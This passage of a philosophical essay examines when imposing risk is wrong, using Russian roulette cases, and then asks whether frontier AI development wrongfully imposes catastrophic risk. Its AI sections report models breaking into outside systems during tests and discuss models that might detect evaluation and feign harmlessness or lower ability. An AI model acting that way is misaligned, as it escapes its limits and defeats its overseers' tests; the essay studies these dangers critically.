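Smith shows that limiting the right to risks above some threshold, an obvious repair, would let a roulette player get round it. Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000. Shooter buys 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, puts a single bullet in one of them, picks a revolver at random and plays Russian roulette on Target. The chance of killing her is one in 600,000, so Shooter has not infringed the right. With enough revolvers, she could make the game less risky than making toast, yet nobody would accept the number of revolvers as a reason to let her play.

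A threshold also gives odd results when a risk falls on many people. In an example of McCarthy's, a landowner wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he tips it into a pond that he shares with one neighbour, there is a one in a thousand chance of harming her. If he tips it into a river, each of the million people downstream faces a chance of one in a million. With a threshold of one in 100,000, he would infringe somebody's rights by using the pond but nobody's by using the river. Yet if the risks are independent, the chance of harming at least one person downstream is

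1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

So a polluter who wanted to respect people's rights would have to choose the river. (A risk of human extinction wouldn't raise this particular problem. Everyone would die together, so the danger to the group would be no greater than the danger to each member.)

McCarthy therefore returns to a right against all risks, but holds that infringing a right is sometimes permissible. For example, if you will die without a drug that your neighbour has plenty of, and there is no time to ask, you may take it even though it belongs to her. In McCarthy's view, you may infringe a right whenever your reasons sufficiently outweigh the burden on the person who holds it, and a neighbour's toaster imposes only a tiny burden. His view also gives a better answer about the river, since the landowner would infringe a million rights by using it and only one by using the pond.

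Smith still objects that people make toast because they like it a little more than bread, and a right that can be overridden for so little can't be worth much. Critics of McCarthy call this the cheapening of rights. McCarthy could perhaps accept this, because a very slight infringement of an important right is still very slight. But he also has to explain why Shooter may not play with her roomful of revolvers, when the risk to Target can be smaller than the risk from a toaster and Shooter might enjoy the game more than most people enjoy toast.

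McCarthy's answer, which develops a suggestion of Thomson's, is that Shooter intends to impose a risk, while someone making toast merely foresees one. Smith has a pair of counterexamples:

- Shooter's toaster breaks, and a stranger offers her a slice of toast if she will play the low-risk game on Target. She has no wish to endanger anyone and only wants the toast. This is hardly an improvement.
- A man who doesn't want any toast runs his toaster solely to expose his neighbour to a tiny risk. There is something wrong with him, but if the neighbour broke his fingers to stop him, our sympathies would switch to the man with the toaster.

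Smith's own solution is to measure the risk by how much explanation the harm would need if it happened. Suppose the low-risk game had killed Target. Nobody would need to ask how this could have happened, because the bullet had to be somewhere. Similarly, some sequence of numbers has to win a lottery, and no sequence needs more explaining than another. But if making toast had killed your neighbour, people would want to know about the wiring, whether there was a gas leak, and why you hadn't raised the alarm.

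To measure this, possible courses of events can be ranked by how normal they are, with the most normal at rank 0. The abnormality of a harm, given an act, is the rank of the most normal course of events in which the act causes the harm, minus the rank of the most normal one in which the act takes place at all. In the roulette case it is zero, however many revolvers Shooter owns, and in the toast case it is high. Smith proposes that we have a right that others not do anything for which the abnormality of our coming to harm as a result is below some threshold. He also accepts ordinary probability as an equally legitimate measure of risk, so he can say that the game with 100,000 revolvers may be morally preferable to the game with one.

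One drawback of Smith's account is that the landowner may infringe nobody's rights by dumping the chemical in the river if a high fence and penalties for trespassing make it abnormal for anyone to touch the water. This holds even if so many people live downstream that one of them will probably climb the fence and come to harm. Smith accepts this, and suggests that anyone who still thinks the river case is worse should appeal to something besides rights. He does not claim to have fully explained why we should have a right against this kind of risk in particular, but tentatively suggests that the reason concerns responsibility. If your toast killed someone, you would be only partly responsible, because faulty wiring or some other accident would also have contributed. Shooter, however, would be fully responsible for killing Target, no matter how unlikely the death was. *Uncertainty, Change,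 and Three Accounts of Risk* argues that no normative theory of decision-making should use an account of risk based on normalcy.

The same paper rejects accounts based on how easily something could have happened, which may be a problem for Bowen, who explains Target's right in a similar way. He borrows an image from the philosopher Timothy Williamson of two motionless balls, one in a hollow and the other on the point of a cone. Neither ball falls, but only the one in the hollow is safe. During the game, Target was like the ball on the cone. Bowen suggests that she has a right against the game only if it leaves her worse off in at least one close possibility, and the loss is serious enough to put Shooter under a duty. The possibility that the bullet was one chamber along is about as close as a possibility can be. A fatal toaster fire normally requires several things to go wrong, so it is presumably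 a more distant possibility.

If McCarthy, Smith or Bowen is right, Shooter infringed a right of Target's, and so wronged her in particular. If Thomson was right, whatever was wrong with the game must be explained some other way. If Smith's version of the right is the best one, a low probability of catastrophe would not by itself make an AI company's conduct comparable to making toast. It would also matter whether the catastrophe would need any special explanation.

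### Wrong because killing is wrong

Most people would say that Shooter's game was wrong because she could have killed the person she put at risk, and wouldn't mention autonomy or abnormality. In *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, Maheshwari (2024) thinks that this answer is basically correct. On what she calls unificationist accounts, it is wrong to risk doing something because it would be wrong to do it. She contrasts these with accounts, including those based on harm and autonomy, that look for a separate objection to the risk.

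Parr and Slavny (2019), in *What's Wrong with Risk?*, argue for a view of this kind. They start from the observation that if an act is wrong, whatever makes it wrong, it is sometimes also wrong to risk doing it. If it would be wrong to destroy the cave painting, although this would harm nobody and close off nobody's options, it would presumably also be wrong to take, for fun, a one in six chance of destroying it. Accounts that explain the wrongness of risk by harm or autonomy cannot explain why taking that chance would be wrong.

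They also object that neither explanation works in a deterministic world. If the chamber under the hammer was always going to be empty, the one-in-six risk existed only relative to what Shooter knew, and it is hard to see how the limits of Shooter's knowledge could have harmed Target or taken anything from her.

Parr and Slavny call their alternative the buck-passing account. On this account, killing Target would be wrong because of certain facts about the killing, such as that it would violate her right to life. Shooter was wrong to pull the trigger because doing so raised the probability of those facts. The account passes the buck by leaving the question of which facts make killing wrong to other theories. It also explains why Shooter's luck doesn't matter. Maheshwari quotes Parr and Slavny as saying that people who take wrongful risks commit wrongs "when they cast the dice", not only when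 they lose.

Maheshwari thinks this is nearly right, but that some of the facts that make an act wrong aren't a matter of probability. Suppose a killer's intention is part of what makes a killing wrong, and Shooter had been hoping for a bullet. Pulling the trigger wouldn't have raised the probability that she had a murderous intention, because she would already have had one. Maheshwari also worries that the account explains almost nothing. Risking killing someone is more or less the same as raising the probability of the facts that make killing wrong, so we learn only that risking is wrong because it is risking.

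Her own proposal, the simple account, is that it is wrong to risk killing because killing is wrong. She calls this connection grounding, which means that one fact holds in virtue of another. If telling your mother that you have a job is wrong because it is a lie, its being a lie grounds its being wrong. Grounding isn't causation, and it runs in only one direction. The wrongness of killing grounds the wrongness of roulette, but not the other way around.

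Thomson raised an apparent problem for explanations like this. If the chamber was empty, Shooter didn't harm Target, so there was no harming of Target whose wrongness could explain anything. Maheshwari replies that this confuses particular facts with general ones. Shooter didn't wrong Target by killing her, because Target wasn't killed. But it is still a fact that killing is wrong, and it would be a fact even if nobody had picked up a gun.

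Both accounts have the advantage of explaining why risks get worse as the thing risked gets worse. Playing roulette with a paintball gun would be much less bad, and a game that put a whole city at risk would be far worse. But philosophers who deny that ethics has true general principles will not accept that "killing is wrong" explains anything. Neither account solves the toaster problem, either. Maheshwari's principle identifies what makes a wrongful risk wrong, but killing is wrong whether you risk it with a revolver or a toaster. She suggests that the benefits of driving to work can outweigh the objection to the danger it creates. This resembles McCarthy's treatment of toast but does not appeal to rights, and it also leaves open why Shooter can't weigh her own enjoyment in the same way.

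Both accounts need a further argument to show that Shooter wronged Target by risking Target's death. Killing Target would have wronged Target, and it is natural to think that the risk wrongs the same person, but the general fact that killing is wrong isn't about Target in particular. The buck-passing account makes the argument easier, at least if one of the facts that Shooter made more probable was a violation of Target's own right. Both accounts could be true even if Shooter wronged no one in particular, which may be useful in thinking about extinction. If causing extinction would be wrong partly because many people would never exist, risking it could still be wrong even though those people are in no position to complain.

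### Fault without a victim

The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd denies that risks are wrongs. In a 1996 article on negligence, which Placani quotes, she argues that to risk is always to risk a wrong, and so "what is wrong cannot therefore be to risk". For example, the wrong that Shooter risked was killing Target. If risking were itself a wrong, its definition would have to mention wrongs, and Hurd thinks this would make it viciously circular.

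We can blame Shooter for being willing to gamble with someone's life for a thrill. But this is a fault in Shooter, and Target has no complaint about anything Shooter did to her. Some people would call the fault a bad trait, although Shooter played only once and may have behaved impeccably ever since.

One advantage of this view is that it handles the toaster case easily. You are not at fault for making toast, because you are not being careless with anyone's life, and your neighbour has no right that needs explaining away. The view also implies that Shooter is at fault however many revolvers she buys.

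The circularity argument isn't very persuasive, though. Placani replies that the risk and its outcome are different wrongs. We mention death to explain why endangering Target is wrong, but we don't mention danger to explain why killing her is wrong, so the explanation isn't circular. If it is wrong to risk killing, it may also be wrong to risk risking it. Shooter might have done that by taking the revolver home when she knew how she behaved after a few drinks. But the explanation of that wrong also ends with killing, and it isn't absurd to think she shouldn't have taken the revolver home.

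Hurd's conclusion might be true even if her argument fails. Smith's signs of a rights infringement don't refute it. The chance of preventing a killing is enough to justify a bystander in breaking Shooter's wrist, and a court could punish Shooter for her recklessness without deciding that she had wronged anybody.

It is harder to explain what should happen if the story comes out years later. Shooter would owe an apology to Target, not to the neighbours or the world at large. The first Jotwell review reports that Oberdiek makes a similar point about a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone. Someone the driver narrowly missed could admit that she had suffered neither injury nor distress, and still truly say that the driver had wronged her. Hurd's defenders could reply that Shooter should apologise for how little she cared. But people don't normally apologise for private attitudes,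 and Target would probably want an apology for what Shooter did with the gun.

### Which of these could Lender be complicit in?

If Hurd is right, Shooter committed no wrong for Lender to be an accomplice to. Lender's willingness to arm someone who had announced what she was going to do is also a fault, but it is separate from Shooter's. If the gun had fired, Lender would have been complicit in a killing, so on this view whether Lender is an accomplice does depend on whether the gun fired.

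On the unificationist accounts, Lender can be complicit in a wrong even if Shooter wronged no one in particular. Complicity requires a wrong, but the wrong need not have a victim. Someone who knowingly supplied the sledgehammer for destroying the cave painting would be an accomplice to its destruction.

If Target has a right against being put at risk, she has a complaint of her own, and Lender shares in a more serious wrong. But it matters which version of the right we accept. On McCarthy's version, you infringe your neighbour's rights whenever you make toast, because toasters sometimes cause fires. The shop that sold you the toaster presumably knows this, so it has knowingly helped you and thousands of other customers infringe people's rights. McCarthy would say that all this is justified. But nearly everyone who sells or invests in anything would then be "complicit in imposing a risk",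 and a financier could admit to it without admitting to any wrongdoing. The accuser would also have to show that the risk was unjustified. On Smith's version, Lender has contributed to an infringement but the shop has not, which is closer to what most people mean when they call someone complicit.

Maheshwari thinks her account can be true alongside others, so someone could hold both that Target has a right not to be subjected to roulette and that roulette is wrong because killing is. These are two fairly independent reasons to think Shooter committed a wrong when she pulled the trigger, and neither depends on treating the risk as a harm. The case for Lender's complicity is therefore strong. The hard cases lie between roulette and toast, and where an AI company falls among them will depend partly on how much good it might do, how many people it endangers, and whether any of them agreed to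 the risk.

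## Is frontier AI development a wrongful imposition of catastrophic risk?

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a case that falls between roulette and toast. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. It would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing all four of you. Nobody sane would agree. Häggström thinks the heads of the leading AI companies have even more reason to hold back than the driver. A new model might do far more good than saving five minutes, but it might also kill eight billion people instead of four, and nobody knows how likely that is. Unlike the driver, the company heads also haven't asked the people they are putting at risk.

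The case against the companies has three premises:

1. The way they are developing AI creates a real chance of catastrophe.
2. They impose this chance on people who have not agreed to it.
3. They have no adequate justification for doing so.

If all three premises are true, the companies are acting wrongly whether or not a catastrophe ever happens, for the same reason that Shooter was wrong to pull the trigger, whatever that reason is. Many outsiders reject the first premise, while the companies mostly accept it and reject the third.

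### Whose numbers are they?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, gave no figure but wrote that extinction, or something about as bad, could come in the next few years.

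None of them was speaking for Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Marks said explicitly he was writing in a personal capacity. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, not a measurement, and that some serious researchers put the risk at effectively zero.

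*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) collects several more figures in support of a worldwide halt. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 AI experts over three rounds, showing them one another's reasons between rounds.

| Whose estimate | Probability | Of what |
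|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (2026) | above 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (2023) | 10–25% | something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist (2023) | 20% | AI turning out to be catastrophic |
| 38% of researchers surveyed at top AI conferences (2023) | 10% or more | an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task |
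| Forecasters in a tournament on existential risk | about 3% | human extinction from AI this century |
| 272 AI experts, on average (late 2025) | 21.5% | catastrophic harm by 2030 from AI with dangerous capabilities |

These are estimates of different things. In the last row, a million deaths or losses of $100 billion would count as catastrophic, which is far short of extinction. Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarise what experts believe, not how often such things happen.

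Some critics think the companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, which would raise their valuations and invite regulation that favours large incumbents. This is hard to reconcile with Coxon's resignation, or with Hubinger's admission that his employer is not clearly on track to solve the problem. A better reason to be cautious about the warnings is that people who take jobs in AI safety were probably worried about extinction before they applied, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

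Other sceptics object to putting numbers on the risk. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that many calculate probabilities for unprecedented events but say almost nothing about the chips, money and politics on which any such AI would depend. One paper suggests that AI agents using language models could bring the risk of catastrophe down to about 0.05%, while another argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make their authors seem precise and authoritative. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, make a similar complaint on behalf of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They argue that calculations of expected value work best with observed frequencies, like those of coin flips, whereas a survey of experts collects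 personal judgments. They also worry that imagined catastrophes draw attention away from the harm AI does now, and that people who call superintelligence inevitable forget that we could decide not to build it.

These objections are good reasons not to treat 10% as a measurement, but they don't show that the risk is small. If you can't tell how many chambers of a revolver are loaded, you shouldn't conclude that none are. Loi and colleagues themselves take long-term risks seriously. Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024, long before the Hugging Face break-in gave new reason to doubt that developers can control their agents.

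When nobody knows the probability of catastrophe, a lot depends on who has the burden of proof. Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by arguing that general intelligence may not even have been good for the long-term survival of the species that evolved it, and adds that this requirement doesn't amount to a ban. A sceptic could fairly reply that developers shouldn't have to disprove every catastrophe someone can imagine. But some of the people building the technology say that the danger is real, and the head of one company has put the risk at 10–25%, which makes it hard for that company to dismiss the risk as science fiction.

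### What can justify endangering people?

In *Risk and Rights* (2012), the philosopher Klaus Steigleder offers a theory of the cases between roulette and toast. He starts from two principles. Everyone has a right not to be exposed by others to risks of serious harm without sufficient reason. Everyone also has a right, within limits, to do things that put others at some risk, because otherwise nobody could do much.

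He then divides risks according to which right would suffer more from a general rule. People may generally take what he calls F-risks (F for freedom), because forbidding them would restrict everyone's freedom too much. One kind of F-risk involves harm that normally doesn't happen and that the person responsible could make good. For example, you may drink coffee while reading a borrowed book if you are careful and could buy another copy, but not if the book is a first edition that the author inscribed to the owner's grandfather. The other kind could kill someone but is under the control of the person taking the risk. Driving imposes an F-risk on pedestrians only if the driver is careful.

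All other risks are W-risks, for well-being, and people may not impose them without a sufficient reason. Steigleder puts risks that could harm a great many people in this group even if they appear controllable. An AI company therefore can't defend a catastrophic risk by comparing itself to a careful driver. It needs one of three reasons:

- The people at risk have given informed and voluntary agreement.
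- Someone else's more fundamental right takes priority in a particular emergency.
- The risk belongs to a practice that is the only way to avoid greater risks, and that leaves everybody's rights better protected than they would otherwise be. Society must then help those who lose out.

These conditions raise five questions about an AI company. Could anyone compensate for the harm? Have the people it endangers agreed to the risk? Do they benefit fairly in return? Is there a safer way to get those benefits? Has the company taken proper precautions?

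### Eighty million expected deaths

Suppose that a company's next model has a 1% chance of killing everyone. This figure is invented, and is much lower than Hubinger's estimate for the decade. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000.

Target's one-in-six risk was nearly 17 times greater than each person's risk of one in a hundred, but one in a hundred is still a lot. According to Bostrom, a healthy person in her early twenties in a rich country has a 0.05–0.08% chance of dying in a given year, so the model would expose her to between 12 and 20 years' worth of that risk at once.

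Shooter may well have treated Target worse than the company treats any one of us, but the company treats eight billion people this way, and each of them has a complaint. Denying that these complaints add up across people would not help the company much, because a 1% chance of being killed gives even one person a serious complaint. That is why you would tell the taxi driver to wait for the bridge.

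Expected deaths are a less reliable guide when the probability of catastrophe is tiny. Häggström calculates that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would kill 8,000 people on average. He takes this figure seriously but does not conclude from it alone that releasing the model is forbidden, because philosophers still disagree about how to weigh minute probabilities of enormous harms. Nobody should worry about a chance of 1 in 10^30, and he suspects that his risk of starting a global catastrophe by crossing the street is higher than that. A 1% chance, however, is not minute, and people buy insurance against less likely events.

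It also matters that everyone would die together. If a factory instead exposed each of eight billion people to an independent 1% chance of death, each person's risk and the expected number of deaths would be the same, but about 80 million people would almost certainly die. With the AI model, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies, which counts in the company's favour. On the other hand, humanity could recover from losing 1% of its members, while extinction would leave no later generations and no chance to learn from the mistake. People can reasonably disagree about which gamble is worse, but it would be strange to think that the company may take its gamble just because the factory's is also bad.

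Extinction also rules out compensation, since nobody would be left to pay or be paid. That doesn't by itself make the risk wrongful, because we let people drive even though a pedestrian they kill can't be compensated. But we allow driving because drivers can control the risk, most people gain from having roads, and courts and insurers can compensate the injured and bereaved. A company that couldn't compensate anyone has to rely more heavily on its other reasons for imposing the risk.

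How high a risk of extinction would be acceptable for the sake of AI? The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a person's answer their Faust parameter, and gives his own as 2%. As Häggström reports, Aaronson thinks it worth running that risk because AI might save us from other threats. Häggström doesn't give his own figure, but says it is well below the current risk, which he puts in double digits. He also points out that a limit for the whole enterprise is not a limit for each release. If every new model had an independent 2% chance of ending the world, then after 35 releases the chance that one of them had done so would be

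1 − 0.98^35 ≈ 51%.

The releases would not be independent, since surviving one model is evidence about the next. But several companies release models, so a limit that each company applied separately to every release would soon fail to limit the total risk.

### Has anybody agreed?

Häggström sees a problem with requiring a company to get consent from everyone whose life it puts at risk, even though the requirement seems obviously right. If each person could veto a project that endangered her, hardly any large project could go ahead. Without a veto, she would have no way to opt out, so it would be misleading to call the arrangement informed consent. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson made this point about engineering projects in general.

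Häggström therefore asks for collective consent. This would require voters who understood AI risk and elections in which it was a central issue, and in 2025 he saw neither. In *Full speed ahead*, he suggests that the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population is the minimum one could ask for. Coxon made the related complaint that private companies shouldn't be making this decision by themselves.

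Opinion polls give some indication of how such a vote might go. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of American adults held that view, 19% thought the pace about right, 2% thought it too slow, and 16% were not sure. YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents also thought it too fast. In a December 2025 Fox News poll that put the argument about rivals to voters, two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten preferred a careful approach.

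None of these polls asked people what chance of catastrophe they would accept. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly may be worried about her job or privacy and dismiss the possibility of extinction. Americans are also only about 4% of the people at risk, and Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* shows that they are more pessimistic than people in most of the 32 countries surveyed, at least about jobs and disinformation. People elsewhere might be more willing to take the risk.

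Even polling everyone with the right question would not settle whether the risk is permissible. Suppose 60% of the world's population accepted the risk. Governments sometimes impose risks on a dissenting minority, for example by building nuclear power stations, but voters chose those governments and can remove them. It is less clear that a company may endanger the other 40% because a poll found majority support.

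About one in four American adults use chatbots every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), but using a chatbot does not amount to consenting to the risk of developing frontier AI. If a baker keeps dynamite in his cellar, his customers don't agree to it by buying bread, and neighbours who don't buy from him have agreed to even less. The polls at least show that the public's silence should not be taken as approval, which is enough to support the second premise.

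### Would the benefits be worth it?

A risk can be worth taking for its benefits, and the benefits of superintelligence might be large. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, which adds up to 80 million in about 470 days. If superintelligence ended all these deaths as soon as it arrived, delaying it by sixteen months to remove a 1% risk of extinction would lead to slightly more expected deaths than it prevented, counting only people alive now. Anyone who cites the 80 million expected deaths from that risk should also consider the deaths that would occur during a delay.

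In Bostrom's models, when safety research reduces the danger over time, some delay, usually of less than ten years, is often better than companies going as fast as they can. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach the necessary capabilities quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

These models leave out future generations, and Häggström thinks they also misjudge what existing people want. He doubts that many would accept a 20% chance, or even a 1% chance, of dying in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. When readers raised similar worries in an online discussion, Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse focusing only on existing people, all things considered. He regards that focus as one part of a more complicated view. So the models don't show that even Bostrom thinks the risk is worth taking.

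It also matters who gets the benefits. A heart patient who survives surgery has the new artery, while a member of the public who survives the arrival of superintelligence has only a chance that somebody will invent the medicine she needs and that she will be able to get it. Steigleder's third justification requires that everyone at risk end up better protected, not just the average person, and he thinks those who gain most should pay most towards insuring the rest. AI companies and their investors would gain sooner and more surely than most people. Steigleder also mentions another of Hansson's proposals, that risks are fair if the people exposed to them impose equally serious risks on others in return. Target had never aimed a revolver at Shooter, and the public doesn't expose AI companies to a comparable risk.

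One might argue that the rights of people who are dying take priority. Steigleder thinks a very good chance of saving some people might justify a small risk to others, but only in particular emergencies. He excludes practices that permanently endanger some people in order to help others. Ageing is an emergency for anyone dying of it, but it is also a problem humanity has always faced. The benefits would give people a good reason to agree to the risk, but it is harder to see how they could justify imposing it without asking.

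### Is there a safer way?

The companies most often justify their work by saying that somebody else would build the technology anyway. If Anthropic stopped, its competitors would continue, and the public might be in more danger because one of the more careful developers would have left the field. Coxon says that many people at Anthropic reason this way, and Marks mentions fear of less responsible competitors as one reason companies keep building. The same argument applies to countries. Scher and colleagues, who want everyone to stop, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

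If this is right, a company could claim that its risky work is the only way to avoid a greater risk, as Steigleder's third justification requires. The company would also have a better defence than Gardner's arms dealer, provided it really is building AI because of its competitors and not for the money.

An arms dealer who makes a sale at least takes it away from another dealer, whereas a careful AI company that joins the race doesn't remove a careless one. Häggström recounts how DeepMind set out to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders started their company partly because they distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later started theirs because they distrusted OpenAI. Each had a reason to think the world would be safer with their company in the race, and as a result four companies were competing.

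The argument that others would go ahead anyway is also odd when all the companies use it. Suppose four housemates are each about to play Russian roulette on Target, and each says that if she put down her revolver, the others would still play. Each may be right that Target would be in danger regardless, but it doesn't follow that Target has no complaint against any of them. They can reasonably say that nobody should blame one of them for failing to stop the game by herself, but they would still have to try to stop it together.

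To their credit, the AI companies have made some effort to find a safer way to develop AI. Anthropic told City AM that it wants the industry to adopt "a lawful, verifiable way to work together" to pace the release of powerful models. Axios describes the companies as practically begging for regulation or a global pause while continuing at full speed. Scher and colleagues have drafted an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs and let inspectors check how chips are used. They admit that it would require large sacrifices, including some of AI's benefits and America's lead, and that there is no political will for it at present. A safer way may therefore exist, but no company can take it alone. This gives companies a real excuse for continuing to develop frontier AI, but does little to justify speeding up or resisting an agreement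 when one is on offer.

A different argument, made by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is that powerful AI will be necessary to make later, more powerful AI safe. This is plausible up to a point, because some failures may appear only in very capable systems, and researchers can't study them in weaker ones. But the argument supports studying the most powerful models that exist, not building more powerful ones as fast as possible. Pachocki seems to accept this distinction. Nolan reports that Pachocki thinks racing towards self-improving AI is risky and favours both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules.

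The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks there is a much easier solution. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the worrying systems are a narrow class of agents that run unsupervised for days with hacking tools and few constraints. He believes the companies could stop developing these with almost no loss of expected revenue, because most of what people want from AI doesn't require them. Newport doubts that such agents could ever become superintelligent, so he is not a natural ally of Hubinger. If Newport is right about the revenue, the appeal to necessity looks weak, since the companies could give up the most dangerous work and keep most of their business. The companies would presumably reply that they hope to use very capable AI to make its successors safe, and that they can't do that with chatbots.

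### Have the companies been careful enough?

Anthropic says it has some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. It tests its models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and has a policy on when to slow down or strengthen its protections. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, after their models broke into outside systems during tests. Nolan adds that both took steps to pause training while they investigated. A company that cared only about winning would not have taken these precautions.

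They were also limited. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August 2026, weeks after disclosing its break-in, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. In July, more than 1,300 employees of the leading companies had signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The Next Web notes that Anthropic had dropped one of its safety commitments in February.

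In any case, Häggström doubts that the companies' tests could detect the danger. Testers can try only a finite number of situations, while users will put the model in countless others. A sufficiently capable model might also realise that it was being tested and pretend to be harmless or less able than it was, so testers can trust the results only if they already know that the model isn't deceiving them. He points out that OpenAI's 2025 framework treated such pretence as something to research, not yet as something to test for. Testing can still reveal dangers that a model isn't hiding, but a model could pass every test and still be dangerous.

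How careful people must be depends on how much they know about controlling the danger. If a mechanic tells a driver that nobody knows how to make brakes for the speed he plans to reach, careful steering isn't enough, and he should not reach that speed. Hubinger is something like the mechanic, and he says there is no plan yet for controlling the danger from AI. Steigleder thinks that when a risk is catastrophic, it is better to do too much to reduce it than too little.

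So if the people building these systems are even roughly right about the danger, the companies' precautions don't justify the risk, the benefits don't replace the public's agreement, and each company's best excuse is what the others are doing. That makes the race pro tanto wrong, and probably wrong all things considered, although a particular company might do better to stay in it than to leave. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion can accept all of this reasoning and still see little wrong with frontier AI.

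### Preparing a risk and imposing one

All of this assumes that the companies are already exposing people to the risk, which Hubinger does not quite claim. He thinks the risk from current models is low, as City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports. He worries about superintelligence that might arise once AI systems help to build more capable successors. The companies could therefore say that they are only preparing to do something dangerous, not yet doing it.

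The main difference between preparing a risk and imposing one is whether the agent still has a choice to make. While Shooter is walking home with the revolver, she can change her mind, and if she does, Target will be safe. Once she has pulled the trigger, whether Target is shot depends only on the cylinder. By this standard, most of what AI companies do today is preparation. Before anyone builds a superintelligence, someone will have to decide to go ahead with a later training run, and they could decide not to.

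Unlike Shooter, who knows when she is pulling the trigger, an AI company may not know when it is imposing the risk. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 said that the model was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources, but that the question needed further research. OpenAI then released the model, much as the physicists of 1945 went ahead with the Trinity nuclear test despite some remaining doubts about igniting the atmosphere. The danger might also come before a release, because testers have to run a model to test it, and the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests. Since nobody can tell in advance which model will be the first dangerous one, Häggström recommends treating each as if it were. Someone who strides through fog towards a cliff is already taking a risk, even if the edge turns out to be a mile away. Today's training runs probably impose some risk in this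 sense, though much less than Hubinger's 10%, which covers everything that might happen in a decade.

The defence based on timing is also hard to reconcile with the one based on rivals. A company can call today's work mere preparation only if it will be able to stop later. But companies also say that they can't stop, because of commercial pressure and because their competitors would continue without them. If that is true, building the next model is more like releasing the handbrake of a lorry at the top of a hill than like buying a revolver. The people in the town below are in danger as soon as the lorry starts to roll, even if it takes years to reach them.

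A company might answer that it could stop but sees no point while others carry on. It then still has a choice, and it has more or less announced what it will choose. Shooter would be in the same position if she bought the revolver and told everyone that she would play that night whatever they said. She would not yet have endangered Target in the way she will when she pulls the trigger, but Target would clearly already have grounds for complaint.

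Perhaps AI companies impose the risk only as a group, and no single company does. Steigleder makes a similar argument about car exhaust. One car's fumes don't noticeably harm anyone's health, but the fumes of millions of cars do, so each driver contributes to a risk without imposing it. He thinks only general rules can deal with such risks, because the danger remains if one driver gives up her car. This argument gives an AI company less of an excuse than it gives a driver, because there are only a few frontier companies, and each noticeably speeds up the race by giving the others something to catch up with.

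It would therefore be an exaggeration to say that AI companies are now doing to the public what Shooter did to Target. If the insiders are right, it is more accurate to say that the companies are imposing a smaller risk that nobody knows how to measure, and preparing to impose a much greater one, on people who haven't agreed to either.

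## How does the law treat dangerous conduct, and those who help it, before any harm is done?

Criminal lawyers have to decide when preparing to do something dangerous becomes doing it, and how to treat people like Lender. Because a court can't leave a case open when the arguments are evenly balanced, the law contains worked-out answers to most versions of the revolver story.

These answers don't settle who is morally guilty. Under the American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, people who helped someone escape from slavery could go to prison for six months, and hardly anyone now thinks they did wrong. Legal innocence doesn't settle the question either. Suppose a man in England hired out a van to robbers on 30 September 2008, knowing what they wanted it for but taking no part in their plot. If the robbers backed out, he had probably committed no offence. If he had done the same thing a day later,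 when new legislation came into force, he would have committed one, though his conduct would have been no worse morally. Legislators also have to consider what prosecutors can prove and how early the police should be able to step in, which have little to do with how much anyone deserves blame.

### What could Shooter be charged with?

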